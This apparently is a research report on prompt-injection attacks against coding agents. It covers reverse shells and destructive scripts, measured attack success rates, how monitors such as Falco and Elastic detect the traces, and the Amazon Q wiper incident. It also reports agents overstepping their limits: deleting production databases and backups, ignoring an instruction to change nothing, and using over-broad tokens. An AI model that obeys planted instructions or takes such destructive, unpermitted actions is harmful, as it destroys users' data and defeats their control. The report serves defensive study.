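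Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In their main test, a user asked the system to open a web page whose text imitated an error report. The agent that read the page passed on the false error. The orchestrator treated it as a genuine problem with the task and had another agent run a downloaded file containing a reverse shell script.

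The attack worked in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. Those figures are the paper's own averages across models. Simple averages of its per-model rates would be higher, from just under 50% to just over 75%. The researchers ran each variant ten times and modified the agent that executes code to stop and record a success just before it would have run the payload.

Ordinary indirect prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same systems. This does not necessarily contradict the hidden-text result from Lupinacci and colleagues, because the two studies used different prompts and agents. Lupinacci and colleagues also counted a model as vulnerable after a single success, which would barely change the success rate reported here.

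A model's refusals did not reliably indicate that the system around it was safe. GPT-4o never ran a reverse shell when the user asked for one directly, but systems built on it ran one in 58% to 90% of the web page tests. Triedman and colleagues describe one run in which an agent refused to produce the code and a different agent wrote it. In another, the user asked for a description of a harmless file, and the system explored the rest of the folder on its own, found one of the attack files and executed it.

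The models in that study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 in two sizes each, are now several generations old, so the rates aren't a sound basis for estimating the risk of a current product.

### Measurements from 2026

AI companies now publish some injection rates in system cards, the safety-test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes a coding test with 40 scenarios. The attacks came from Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attacks after failures. Shade first refined its attacks on the same scenarios with earlier models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario on the newer ones. The table gives the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Probes are an additional safeguard that checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

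| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Attacks on Opus 4.8 without extended thinking succeeded in 17.44% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 0.56% of attempts and 13 scenarios for Opus 5. That 0.56% is about 45 successful attacks. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about 27 would have had at least one success, so Opus 5 must have been much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. An attacker who found one of the more vulnerable scenarios would succeed much more often than the overall rate suggests.

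Anthropic says the test favours the attacker in some ways, because a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks discovery with each failed attempt. It may also favour the model, since Shade had practised on older models, not the ones in the table. *IterInject* (2026) suggests that practice on the actual target helps. Against Claude Code, a plain injection achieved 1 of 9 goals, while an attack refined repeatedly using the agent's responses achieved 5. The refined attack achieved two of the three goals that involved running something, such as a shell command, but none of the three that involved lasting changes to files.

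Comparing rates from different editions of a test can also be misleading. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Opus 4.8, a later model, is unlikely to have become so much easier to attack, so a harder test would better explain its higher rate.

To compare models from different companies, Anthropic used a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Its attacks aim at irreversible harm, including data destruction and system compromise, so it is closer than most benchmarks to testing reverse shells and destructive scripts, although the results don't separate the two. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's most capable model in that series),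 and 43.9% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison. It also tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may add safeguards of their own.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 are broadly consistent with the 2025 studies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injection rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

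*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the public competition that led to Gray Swan's benchmark. Participants succeeded in 2.51% of their attempts on coding agents. This rate is hard to compare with the AIShellJack rates because the competition set a stricter standard. The agent had to carry out the harmful action, and its visible reply had to meet further conditions, such as hiding the injection from the user. An agent that ran the command and then told the user about it could count as a failed attack, even though the damage would have been the same.

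Tests by outside researchers tend to give higher rates than the companies' own tests, partly because the researchers often use older models. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that standard indirect injections succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% of the time against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under attack, Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 70.0% for Codex. An agent that gets less done has fewer opportunities to do harm, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

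The rate can also depend on what the user asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid secret-stealing code in the test or build files of 20 real software projects, then gave Codex with GPT-5.4 various tasks over 1,920 runs. The payload succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, 24.9% when it was to set up the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Running the tests was also the riskiest task in smaller experiments with GPT-5.5, with an agent called OpenCode and with Claude Code.

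Liu and colleagues found that the request hardly mattered, but their attack was in a rule file, which the editor gives to the model whatever the task. The code that stole secrets, by contrast, had to be executed. An agent asked to run the tests executes the test files, but one fixing a bug may never do so. A reverse shell or destructive script could have reached the machine in the same way as this secret-stealing payload.

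Zhu and colleagues also added security rules to the agent's instructions, such as one against running unverified code. The agent then warned the user more often, but the attacks' success rate did not clearly fall. The warning often came after the payload had run.

An agent that rarely runs hostile commands on a benchmark may still run them when an attack is designed for a particular task. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted more than 99% of Shade's attempts, but it ran the hostile program in the AI Now Institute's geopy test.

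### What the experiments supplied for the attacker

Each of these experiments started with hostile text or code already in the agent's path. Liu and colleagues named the poisoned rule file in the user's request. Lupinacci and colleagues put their whole instruction in a single passage of the document to make the agent more likely to retrieve it. Forever Security's rates for Codex and Claude Code apply only when the planted file is already in the folder. A real attacker has to get it there, and a success rate of 84% does not measure how many developers will open such a file.

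*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) comes closer to real conditions because it tested current models on attacks found hidden in GitHub projects. The stronger models generally refused to answer or pointed out the injection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer in 16 of 43 runs and identified the injection in 24, often while completing the legitimate task. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22. Some of these refusals continued after the researchers removed the hidden text (4 runs for Sonnet and 6 for Opus), so in those runs the models were apparently reacting to something harmless.

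A smaller, faster model did worse. In one case it contacted an attacker-controlled address and printed the machine's environment variables. The paper describes this as the most exposed configuration, since a company running an agent on every new bug report will naturally choose a cheap model. Removing hidden comments before the agent reads a page would have stopped these attacks completely, but would also remove any legitimate instructions that a project keeps in them.

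Auto-approval was also on throughout the AIShellJack tests, so no user had the chance to refuse a command. Liu and colleagues believe that attacks can succeed without auto-approval, but their main rates don't measure how often. That would probably depend on how routine the command looked.

The rates also don't measure whether the victim's machine or network would have stopped the payload. Lupinacci and colleagues used a standard Linux installation with nothing added, and Triedman and colleagues ended each run before the payload could start. Zhu and colleagues collected the stolen secret on a server inside the same isolated environment as the agent, so the data never had to pass a company's firewall. A firewall that allowed outgoing connections only to approved addresses should have blocked every reverse shell in the 18-model study, without changing how often the models tried to run one.

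## What traces does a reverse shell leave?

A reverse shell opens only after the agent has run a hostile command, so its traces are in the operating system and on the network. An interpreter starts as a descendant of the agent's process, with its input and output connected to a network socket. The connection stays open while the attacker explores the system, collects credentials and sets up a way to regain access. Ordinary development produces most of these events too, so their order and combination help distinguish an attack.

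### An interpreter started under the agent

When a program starts, monitoring software can record its name, arguments, user account and parent process. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes audit services such as auditd as the main source of these records on Linux. A coding agent starts a shell for nearly every command, so a shell whose parent process is an agent is weak evidence of an attack.

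The security company Field Effect caught a Cursor agent downloading and running AMOS, a program that steals data from Macs, because the file came from an untrusted source. However, the company notes that coding agents also download scripts and open many files quickly during normal work.

The programs between the agent and the shell are more informative. Falco is an open-source monitor for Linux, and its *Default Rules* include an optional rule for network tools that run while npm installs a package. Package installers often start shells, but they have less reason to start a general-purpose network tool. NVIDIA's poisoned package opened its reverse shell during installation, when a rule like this applies.

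Process ancestry may also no longer link a shell to the agent by the time an investigator examines the machine. If a parent process exits, the operating system assigns its children to another process, often a system one. Monitoring software therefore has to record the whole chain of parent processes when each process starts.

### Input and output joined to the connection

Linux gives each open file or connection in a process a number, called a file descriptor. By convention, 0 is for input, 1 is for output and 2 is for error messages. In *Hunting reverse shells*, Pellitteri and Susini (2025) break the simplest kind of reverse shell into system calls. A program creates a socket and connects it to the attacker's machine. It duplicates the socket's descriptor onto 0, 1 and usually 2, then replaces itself with a shell, which inherits these streams.

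Falco's rule for redirected input and output concerns the duplication step. It fires when all of the following are true:

- A process makes a system call from the dup family, which duplicates a descriptor.
- The process is in a container.
- The call returns 0, 1 or 2, which means the copy has become one of the standard streams.
- The descriptor refers to an IPv4 or IPv6 network connection.
- The organisation has not listed this activity as a known exception.

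These conditions don't depend on the text of a command. The rule also doesn't require a shell, which makes it noisy because harmless programs sometimes use a network connection as their input. It also fires once for each redirected stream, so one reverse shell can cause three alerts. Falco gives the rule a low priority, NOTICE, and recommends adjusting it to the environment.

Pellitteri and Susini, who work for Sysdig, the company that created Falco, describe a more selective replacement. It checks a shell as it starts and raises an alert, which Sysdig treats as critical, if the shell's input and at least one of its output streams lead to the same remote connection. Aqua Security's *Standard I/O Over Socket* documents a similar check in Tracee, another Linux monitor, that looks for both the duplication and the outgoing connection.

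Reverse-shell rules can raise false alarms on developers' machines. Pellitteri and Susini name VS Code's remote terminals and the servers behind Cursor and Windsurf as causes, and coding agents often run in these products. They call the false positive rate low but give no figure. Carter (2026) reports in *Runtime security for AI coding agents* that Sysdig has also added rules specifically for coding agents, which run alongside its reverse-shell rules.

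Falco's standard rule covers only containers. An organisation would have to change the rule to cover an agent that runs directly on a developer's Linux laptop, and would need different software for a Mac.

### A connection that stays open

A reverse shell has to stay connected for as long as the attacker wants to type, whereas a package download usually ends within seconds or minutes. While the shell is open, small amounts of data pass in both directions. Aqua Security lists persistent two-way traffic, unexpected addresses and unusual port numbers as signs of a reverse shell. Encryption hides the commands from a network monitor, but the monitor can still record the address, duration and amount of data.

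A connection's duration alone is a poor test, because an agent may also keep a connection to its model provider open. The destination is more useful. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025), a rule from a security software company, fires when an AI tool on a Mac contacts a domain that is new for it and not on a list of familiar services, such as model providers, code repositories and package registries. The rule has medium severity, which seems right, since a developer may ask an agent to read new websites several times a day.

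The rule applies to the AI tools and some package runners, but a reverse shell's connection often belongs to a shell or interpreter further down the process chain. Someone then has to trace that process's ancestry to link it to the tool or runner.

An organisation can instead list every approved destination and raise an alert for anything else. Falco has deprecated its rule for this and disabled it by default, because each organisation must first learn what its machines normally contact. According to Falco, however, network rules "can often provide the only definitive evidence". A list of approved destinations is realistic for a build server that contacts the same few services every night, but a developer's laptop would need constant exceptions.

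### What the attacker does with the shell

An attacker on an unfamiliar machine will probably check which account the shell is using, what else is running and which other machines are reachable. The commands for these checks are harmless on their own, and agents run many of them to diagnose ordinary faults.

Commands that run without a matching tool call are better evidence of a reverse shell. The attacker's commands arrive over the network and run as child processes of the shell, so the agent's log contains the command that opened the shell but not the ones that followed. A long build script also starts programs without a separate tool call for each, but it would not normally pause for several minutes and then list the machine's user accounts.

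Pauses and typing errors in a shell session suggest that a person is entering the commands, but their absence proves little because attacks can also be automated. Elastic's *AI Security*, an index of the company's articles, describes five automated attack frameworks that act in bursts of 2 to 25 seconds.

Falco's standard rules for credential access cover searches for private keys, passwords and AWS credentials, as well as unexpected programs that open sensitive files. According to Falco, the searches are associated mainly with unsophisticated attackers, and the rules are a baseline. An attacker can read keys in environment variables without opening a file, so the victim should replace those keys after a confirmed reverse shell, even if there is no record that anyone read them.

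Attempts to persist leave longer-lasting traces because they must change something that outlives the connection. Hall and Engelbrecht mention adding an SSH key (which permits remote login), scheduling a job and installing a backdoor. Falco has rules for new SSH keys, scheduled jobs and changes to the files that a shell runs at start-up, but an administrator must install all three separately. According to Falco's July 2025 overview, only 25 of its 90 rules come with the standard package.

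### Which traces remain in each kind of reverse shell

A defender can sort reverse shells by the program that holds the connection. The categories overlap, since a Python interpreter is also a built-in system tool on many machines.

| Kind | What usually remains | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the system's own tools | A familiar program with unusual arguments, an outgoing connection, often redirected streams | An unfamiliar file on disk |
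| Run by a language interpreter | Python, Perl or a similar program that connects out and starts other programs | A shell joined directly to the connection, or any shell at all |
| Kept in memory | A running process and its connection | A program file to scan or examine later |
| Carried by legitimate tunnelling software | A known tunnel program and a connection to its provider | The attacker's own address, and a shell joined to the connection |

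**Shells built from the system's own tools** leave no foreign program for a virus scanner to find, so many detection rules search command text instead. For example, Elastic's *Potential Reverse Shell Activity via Terminal* (2020) matches shell processes on Linux and macOS with suspicious arguments. Such rules work well when an agent copies a familiar command. But Trizna and colleagues cite research showing that at least 30 legitimate Linux programs can be repurposed for reverse shells and similar techniques. They also give two commands that do the same thing but share so little text that a rule written for one would miss the other.

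Encoding makes text matching even harder, because the original words don't appear until a program on the victim's machine decodes the command, just before it runs. *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (2024) argues that Windows commands can be disguised in too many ways for anyone to write a signature for each. *SENTINEL* (2026) adds that existing methods also fail on attacks split into several stages. Both propose machine-learned detectors instead.

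A system-call rule can still detect an encoded reverse shell because, once decoded, the command has to request a connection and redirect its streams like any other reverse shell. In the 0DIN demonstration, the DNS record decoded to an ordinary Bash reverse shell, so Falco's redirection rule should have fired if the agent had been working in a monitored Linux container, though Hall and Engelbrecht did not test this. The decoding can also be a trace, since few development tasks need to decode a string and pass it straight to a shell.

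**Shells run by a language interpreter** don't always have their input and output redirected to the network. The interpreter can keep the connection itself and exchange data with the shell through pipes, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Falco's redirection rule does not match these shells because their input and output lead to pipes. Some interpreters start each requested program themselves, without a shell.

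Detecting these reverse shells requires matching a sequence of events. Elastic's *Potential Reverse Shell via Suspicious Child Process* looks for interpreters and network tools that start and then connect to an address outside the machine. Elastic's *Potential Reverse Shell* looks for network activity followed by a new shell. Sysdig's version also tracks the pipes and the creation of the second process. Each additional condition excludes some harmless programs, but the monitor has to store earlier events and link them correctly.

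**Programs that stay in memory** have no ordinary file on disk. Linux lets a program create a file that exists only in memory and then execute it. Falco has a critical-priority rule for this, which applies inside and outside containers. The process and its connection are visible while it runs. A restart destroys the program, so an investigator needs a copy of the machine's memory before anyone turns the machine off.

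Many malicious programs start from a file, even if they delete it later. Elastic's rule *Potential Reverse Shell via Suspicious Binary* detects a program that is run manually or from a commonly abused folder, then makes a network connection and opens a shell.

**Legitimate tunnelling software** makes a service on a private machine reachable from the internet without changing the firewall. The tunnel program connects out to its provider, which gives the service a public address and passes visitors' traffic back through that connection. Developers use these tunnels to show colleagues an unfinished website. If the service offers remote login or can run commands, an attacker can use it much like a reverse shell.

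Falco's redirection rule may not fire when an attacker uses a tunnel, because the tunnel program holds the network connection and doesn't need to attach it to a shell's standard streams. The shell can receive its commands from a local service instead. The victim's machine also connects to the tunnel provider rather than to the attacker, so its logs may contain only a reputable company's address. SSH can carry a similar connection, and Falco has a separate standard rule for outgoing SSH on some non-standard ports. Falco recommends that organisations adapt the list of ports to their own network.

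### Reverse tunnels under a coding agent, July 2026

Mika Ayenson's *Living off the coding agent* (Elastic, 2026) reconstructs several days of activity on a Mac with Claude Code installed. Two investigations led Elastic's analysts to the machine on 23 July. One began because a process descended from the agent had contacted a domain with a poor reputation, and the other began with a group of related alerts. The analysts then looked at the machine's earlier alerts.

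On 20 July, Elastic's software started to classify VPN and tunnel programs on the Mac as malicious files, first Pritunl and later WireGuard. Both programs have ordinary uses, and Ayenson accepts that such classifications can be noise. There were also alerts about commands that explore a system.

On 21 July, a shell ran a Python script from a temporary folder, and the script contacted an analytics service. The form of the request suggested that the script was fetching data rather than sending it out. The same day, a general file utility modified Claude Code's memory file for a project. This could have been an attempt to influence later sessions, but the agent may have been updating its notes.

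On 22 July, alerts about programs started by AI tools rose sharply. Routine work often triggers these alerts, so they helped establish the timing and process ancestry but were not evidence of an attack.

The main sequence occurred on 23 July, while Claude Code was running with an option that skips permission prompts. A shell running under it repeatedly requested a login page at a temporary public address from a free tunnel provider. Once the page responded, the shell submitted a username and password and retrieved figures on spending and advertisements. The session also started Cloudflare's tunnel program to publish a service from the laptop, and Elastic's software flagged a copy of ngrok, another tunnel program.

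The session then created LaunchAgents, files that make macOS start programs automatically. One was a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds, and the names of the others suggest they kept a local server and its tunnels running. This triggered Elastic's rule for persistence through an AI tool. The session also checked which related processes were active. Some ngrok alerts now showed launchd, the macOS system process that starts LaunchAgents, as the immediate parent process, which no longer linked ngrok to the agent.

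Elastic does not establish whether somebody injected instructions into the agent, its user asked for the tunnels, or somebody misused the agent in another way. Ayenson reports no injection and does not call the activity confirmed malware.

Much of the evidence fits a user who wanted to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere. That user would publish the dashboard, log in to test it and keep the tunnel running, but an intruder who wanted lasting access to the same figures might do so too. The repeated login requests could come from malware contacting its controller or from a script waiting for a server to start. The Russian in some status messages is equally weak evidence of an intrusion, since developers commonly write such messages in their own language.

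Elastic's records also lacked the arguments of the Cloudflare command, so Ayenson gives a typical form of the command. The arguments would normally show which local service the tunnel exposed. The agent's conversation history could be even more useful, because it might show who or what asked for the tunnel.

Ayenson describes a reverse tunnel but does not report a shell with its input and output on a remote connection, so the case does not demonstrate a reverse shell. No single Elastic rule covered the whole sequence. Ayenson recommends keeping alerts for reverse tunnels and persistence at high severity even when a trusted agent started the activity, and recording both explanations if the evidence supports both.

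The article also describes shorter cases on other machines, again without establishing a cause. In one, a Cursor agent tried to extract decrypted passwords and tokens from the Mac's keychain, and security software blocked it. The machine with the tunnels also had a keychain alert, but it came from expected behaviour, because Claude Code reads its own login token from the keychain.

### An illustrative event log

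The log below is invented. It shows an agent working in a monitored Linux container after a user asks it to set up an unfamiliar project. The payload is a simple reverse shell that attaches a shell directly to the network connection.

The alarm should fire when a shell starts with its input and output on the new connection. The redirection just before that could still come from a harmless network program, but a build container has very little reason to give an unknown outside address control of a shell. If the redirection rule rarely fires in a particular environment, the defender could raise the alarm at the redirection instead. A tunnel like the one in Elastic's case might never produce either event. The earliest reasonable time to raise the alarm would then be when an unrequested tunnel starts below the agent in the process tree.

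| Time | Event | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | The agent makes a tool call that runs the project's setup command | Normal |
| 10:02:06 | The setup script starts a shell | Normal during installation |
| 10:02:06 | The script looks up a text record for a domain new to this machine | Unusual, worth keeping |
| 10:02:07 | A program decodes a string and passes the result to another shell | Suspicious, but some installers do this |
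| 10:02:07 | A process connects to an unfamiliar outside address | Suspicious in combination with the decoding |
| 10:02:07 | The process duplicates the connection onto descriptors 0, 1 and 2 | Falco's redirection rule fires at low priority |
| **10:02:07** | **A shell starts with its input and output on that connection** | **First event that justifies an alarm** |
| 10:02:09 | The setup command finishes, and the agent reports success | The shell is still running |
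| 10:03:31 | The shell runs commands that list accounts and processes, with no matching tool calls | Somebody is using the shell |
| 10:04:50 | A program below the shell opens a file of cloud credentials | The owner must replace the credentials |
| 10:06:12 | A process below the shell adds a new SSH key | Closing the connection will no longer be enough |

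## What traces does a destructive script leave, and how fast does it act?

A destructive script usually leaves none of a reverse shell's network traces, so defenders have to look for the destruction itself, which may be over in seconds. The most widely reported attempt to destroy data through a compromised agent, the tampered release of Amazon Q Developer in July 2025, is not known to have deleted anything. The best evidence of what such damage looks like therefore comes from accidents in which uncompromised agents deleted real data.

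### How a wiping instruction got into Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that many programmers use through an extension for the editor VS Code. Amazon keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository. In 2025, AWS CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building and testing software, automatically ran builds on changes that outsiders proposed to that repository.

CodeBuild needs an access token to work with GitHub. According to an AWS bulletin (2025), a proposed change could include code that took this token from the build machine's memory. The token allowed changes to the repository. A read-only token would have been of little use, since anyone can read a public repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped" and confirms that the attacker used it to add malicious code, which Amazon's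 release process then included automatically.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates most of these steps from public GitHub records:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker's account adds the wiping instruction to a backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The same account changes the packaging script so that it fetches this file during a release build |
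| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request removes the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The first press report appears |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its security bulletin |

The hostile instruction was in a file that the extension's main code downloaded, not in the code itself. As in the 0DIN demonstration, a reviewer would have had to follow the download to find it.

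When a user opened VS Code, the altered extension was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with approval prompts turned off and give it the instruction. The agent would then have deleted the user's files and settings, and used any AWS credentials it found to delete the user's cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* lists three kinds of cloud target: S3 buckets (file storage), EC2 instances (rented virtual servers) and IAM users (accounts that people and programs use to log in to AWS). Deleting the IAM users could also have locked out the staff responding to the attack.

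### Why it failed, and how Amazon withdrew it

According to AWS, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. *CodeBreach*, a report by the security company Wiz on a later CodeBuild flaw, attributes the failure to a typo but says the payload did execute on users' machines. The public vulnerability record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), largely reconciles the two accounts. The injected code ran when the extension started, but the error kept it from successfully calling the command-line agent, so the agent never received the instruction.

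The attacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning and to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). This claim can't be verified from the code, because a deliberate syntax error looks the same as an accidental one. 404 Media, which published the first press report, *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, judged the risk of wiped computers to be low. The attacker's access was more dangerous than this payload, because the attacker could have used the same token to deliver one that worked.

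In December 2025, Amazon was still saying that the attack had affected no customer resources (Fortune, 2025). Corey Quinn, an AWS commentator quoted by The Stack, doubts that Amazon could know this, because the instruction told the agent to list its deletions in a file on the user's own machine, which Amazon couldn't inspect. He is right about the file, but Amazon's claim doesn't depend on it, because if the error was in the released code, it should have stopped the call on every machine.

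AWS learned of the CodeBuild flaw from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. While investigating their report, it found that an attacker had already used the flaw and traced the malicious commit. It replaced the token, removed the code and withdrew version 1.84.0. Existing installations still contained the inert code, so AWS told users to update. It also published the file's hash, a fingerprint that organisations could use to identify the bad version.

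Accounts of the dates differ. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, reports that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the clean version followed a day later. GitHub records date the clean version to 19 July, which would mean 1.84.0 was the newest version for about 31 hours. Somebody at Amazon had probably noticed the problem by 18 July, because three people reviewed the change that removed the downloader, and Zenity Labs found this unusual for the project. Users who had installed 1.84.0 received no public warning for another four days. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations covers every version of the extension, so it greatly overstates how many people could have received 1.84.0.

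### Traces on the local machine

A program that deletes a folder normally lists the contents, makes a system call to delete each file, and then removes the empty folder. One tool call can therefore cause tens of thousands of deletion events from a single process. Overwriting files also produces a long run of write calls. Encryption adds reads, because the program needs the original contents, and it often renames the files.

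A burst of deletions is weak evidence of an attack on its own. A JavaScript project can contain tens of thousands of package files, and an agent that reinstalls the packages may delete them all first. Deletion outside the project folder is more suspicious, but the text of a command may not show where the files really are.

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear local. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the developer's live files. A monitor that checked only the paths in the command could have missed that the deletion extended beyond the test environment, because it would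 have needed to resolve each link to find the files' true location.

Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a similar accident from November 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it. The shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so it passed the home folder's path to the deletion program. The agent's log would contain the tilde, but the operating system's record of the new process would contain the full path.

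Failed deletions also leave traces. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project. Codex began deleting everything on the drive, and the user noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared for protected files. In total, the user lost about 700 GB. A script that ignores project boundaries will eventually reach files it doesn't have permission to delete, and ordinary clean-up rarely produces a run of permission errors from one process.

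Deleting backups deserves a separate alarm. Extortionists often delete backups before they encrypt anything, so the deletion may be the only warning before the main damage. Coding agents rarely need to delete backups in routine work. An accident may remove backups because they are stored among the deleted files. The 48,218-file deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which normally sits inside the project folder and holds earlier versions of the files, and the developer could not recover the file history.

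### Deletions that only the cloud provider records

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It then used a token that was intended for a limited purpose but gave broad control over the company's Railway account. With that token, it deleted a storage volume that also held the backups, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The most recent remaining restore point was months old, and customers lost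 recent bookings.

The developer's machine would have shown no burst of file deletions. Its security software could have recorded a connection to Railway, but the company's agent had reason to connect there anyway. Railway received a request with a valid token. Similarly, if the Amazon Q instruction had worked, the victim's computer would have shown AWS's command-line program starting and connecting to AWS. The loss of the buckets, servers and accounts would have appeared only in AWS's audit log.

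On AWS this log is called CloudTrail. Each entry gives the identity that made the call, the time, the network address it came from and the resource it affected. By default, CloudTrail records the deletion of a bucket or the termination of a server, but not the deletion of individual files inside a bucket. AWS won't delete a bucket that still contains files, so a script has to empty it first. It may delete thousands of files without leaving an entry in the default log, and the first recorded event may be the removal of the empty bucket. Customers can turn on file-level logging for a fee.

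### How many files are lost before an alarm takes effect

If a script deletes files at a steady rate, the loss is

files lost = min(N, r × t),

where N is the number of files the script can reach, r is the number it deletes each second, and t is the time in seconds from the first deletion until somebody or something stops it. The delay t covers more than detection. The event has to reach the monitor and match a rule, and then a person or program has to end the process.

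Suppose a script can reach 300,000 files and deletes 2,000 a second. It would delete them all in 150 seconds, but if someone responded to an alarm and stopped it after 10 seconds, 20,000 would be lost. The table compares this hypothetical case with the deletion of 48,218 files in 103 seconds, an average of about 468 files a second.

| Delay before the script stops | Lost of 300,000 files, at 2,000 a second | Lost of 48,218 files, at 468 a second |
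|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,000 | about 470 |
| 10 seconds | 20,000 | about 4,700 |
| 60 seconds | 120,000 | about 28,000 |
| 103 seconds | 206,000 | All |
| 150 seconds | All | All |

A person will rarely be able to notice a message, read it and find the right process within a minute. In either case, saving most of the files would probably require software that stops the process automatically.

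The formula counts files but ignores their value, so it doesn't show that a script that starts with the victim's most important folder may do most of its harm in the first second. The formula also doesn't apply to overwriting, where the time depends on the amount of data. At an assumed 500 MB a second, overwriting 700 GB would take about 23 minutes. That might be long enough for a person to step in, unless the script overwrites only part of each file.

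By the formula, detection has almost no chance of limiting the damage from a single cloud call. PocketOS had one volume to lose, so N was 1, and the loss was complete as soon as Railway carried out the request. An alarm could at most have prevented a second mistake. A confirmation step or a narrower token would have been needed to stop the call beforehand. Longer scripts can also do damage before they are detected. CloudTrail typically delivers its log files about five minutes after a call, and a script that deleted one cloud resource every two seconds would remove 150 in that time.

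### Deletions by agents that nobody had attacked

In July 2025, before PocketOS lost its production database to an agent, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database, although he had told it to make no more changes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, July 2026) describes another case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

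| Date | Agent | What it deleted | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit's agent | A production database | Disregard of an instruction to change nothing |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | Files in a home folder | A folder name with a special meaning to the shell |
| Early 2026 | Claude Cowork | 15,000 to 27,000 family photos | Deletion beyond the files the user had allowed |
| April 2026 | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | A production database and its backups | A guess about what the call would affect, and an over-broad token |
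| July 2026 (reported) | Claude Opus 5 | A production database | Confusion between production and test |
| September 2026 | Claude Code | 48,218 files | Links that led out of the test environment |

The evidence for these cases is thin. Most of it comes from the people who lost the data, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. We also can't tell from these cases how often agents delete the wrong thing, because people have little reason to report a clean-up that went well.

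Even the people involved may disagree about whether to blame the agent. The Financial Times attributed a brief interruption of AWS's cost-tracking service in December 2025 to AI. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Both explanations could be partly true, because an agent's mistake does much more damage when its permissions are too broad, as the PocketOS case illustrates.

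### Which records can show whether an attacker was involved

All the warning signs described above have also occurred in accidents. A planted instruction to delete the same data could have produced the same system calls, from the same process, under the same user account, so the host trace shows the agent's actions but not the reason for them.

Process ancestry is occasionally a useful clue. A working version of the Amazon Q payload would have started an agent as soon as the editor opened, before the user had asked for anything. But a user may have set up an agent to start automatically, so an investigator would still have to find out what launched it and what instructions it received.

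| Record | What it can show | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's session log | The user's request, the text the agent read and each tool call | The payload ran inside a script that the agent never read |
| Saved copies of the pages and files the agent read | Whether planted text asked for the deletion | Nobody saved them before the attacker changed the originals |
| The product's version and file hash | Whether the user had a release known to be malicious | Nobody has identified the bad release yet |
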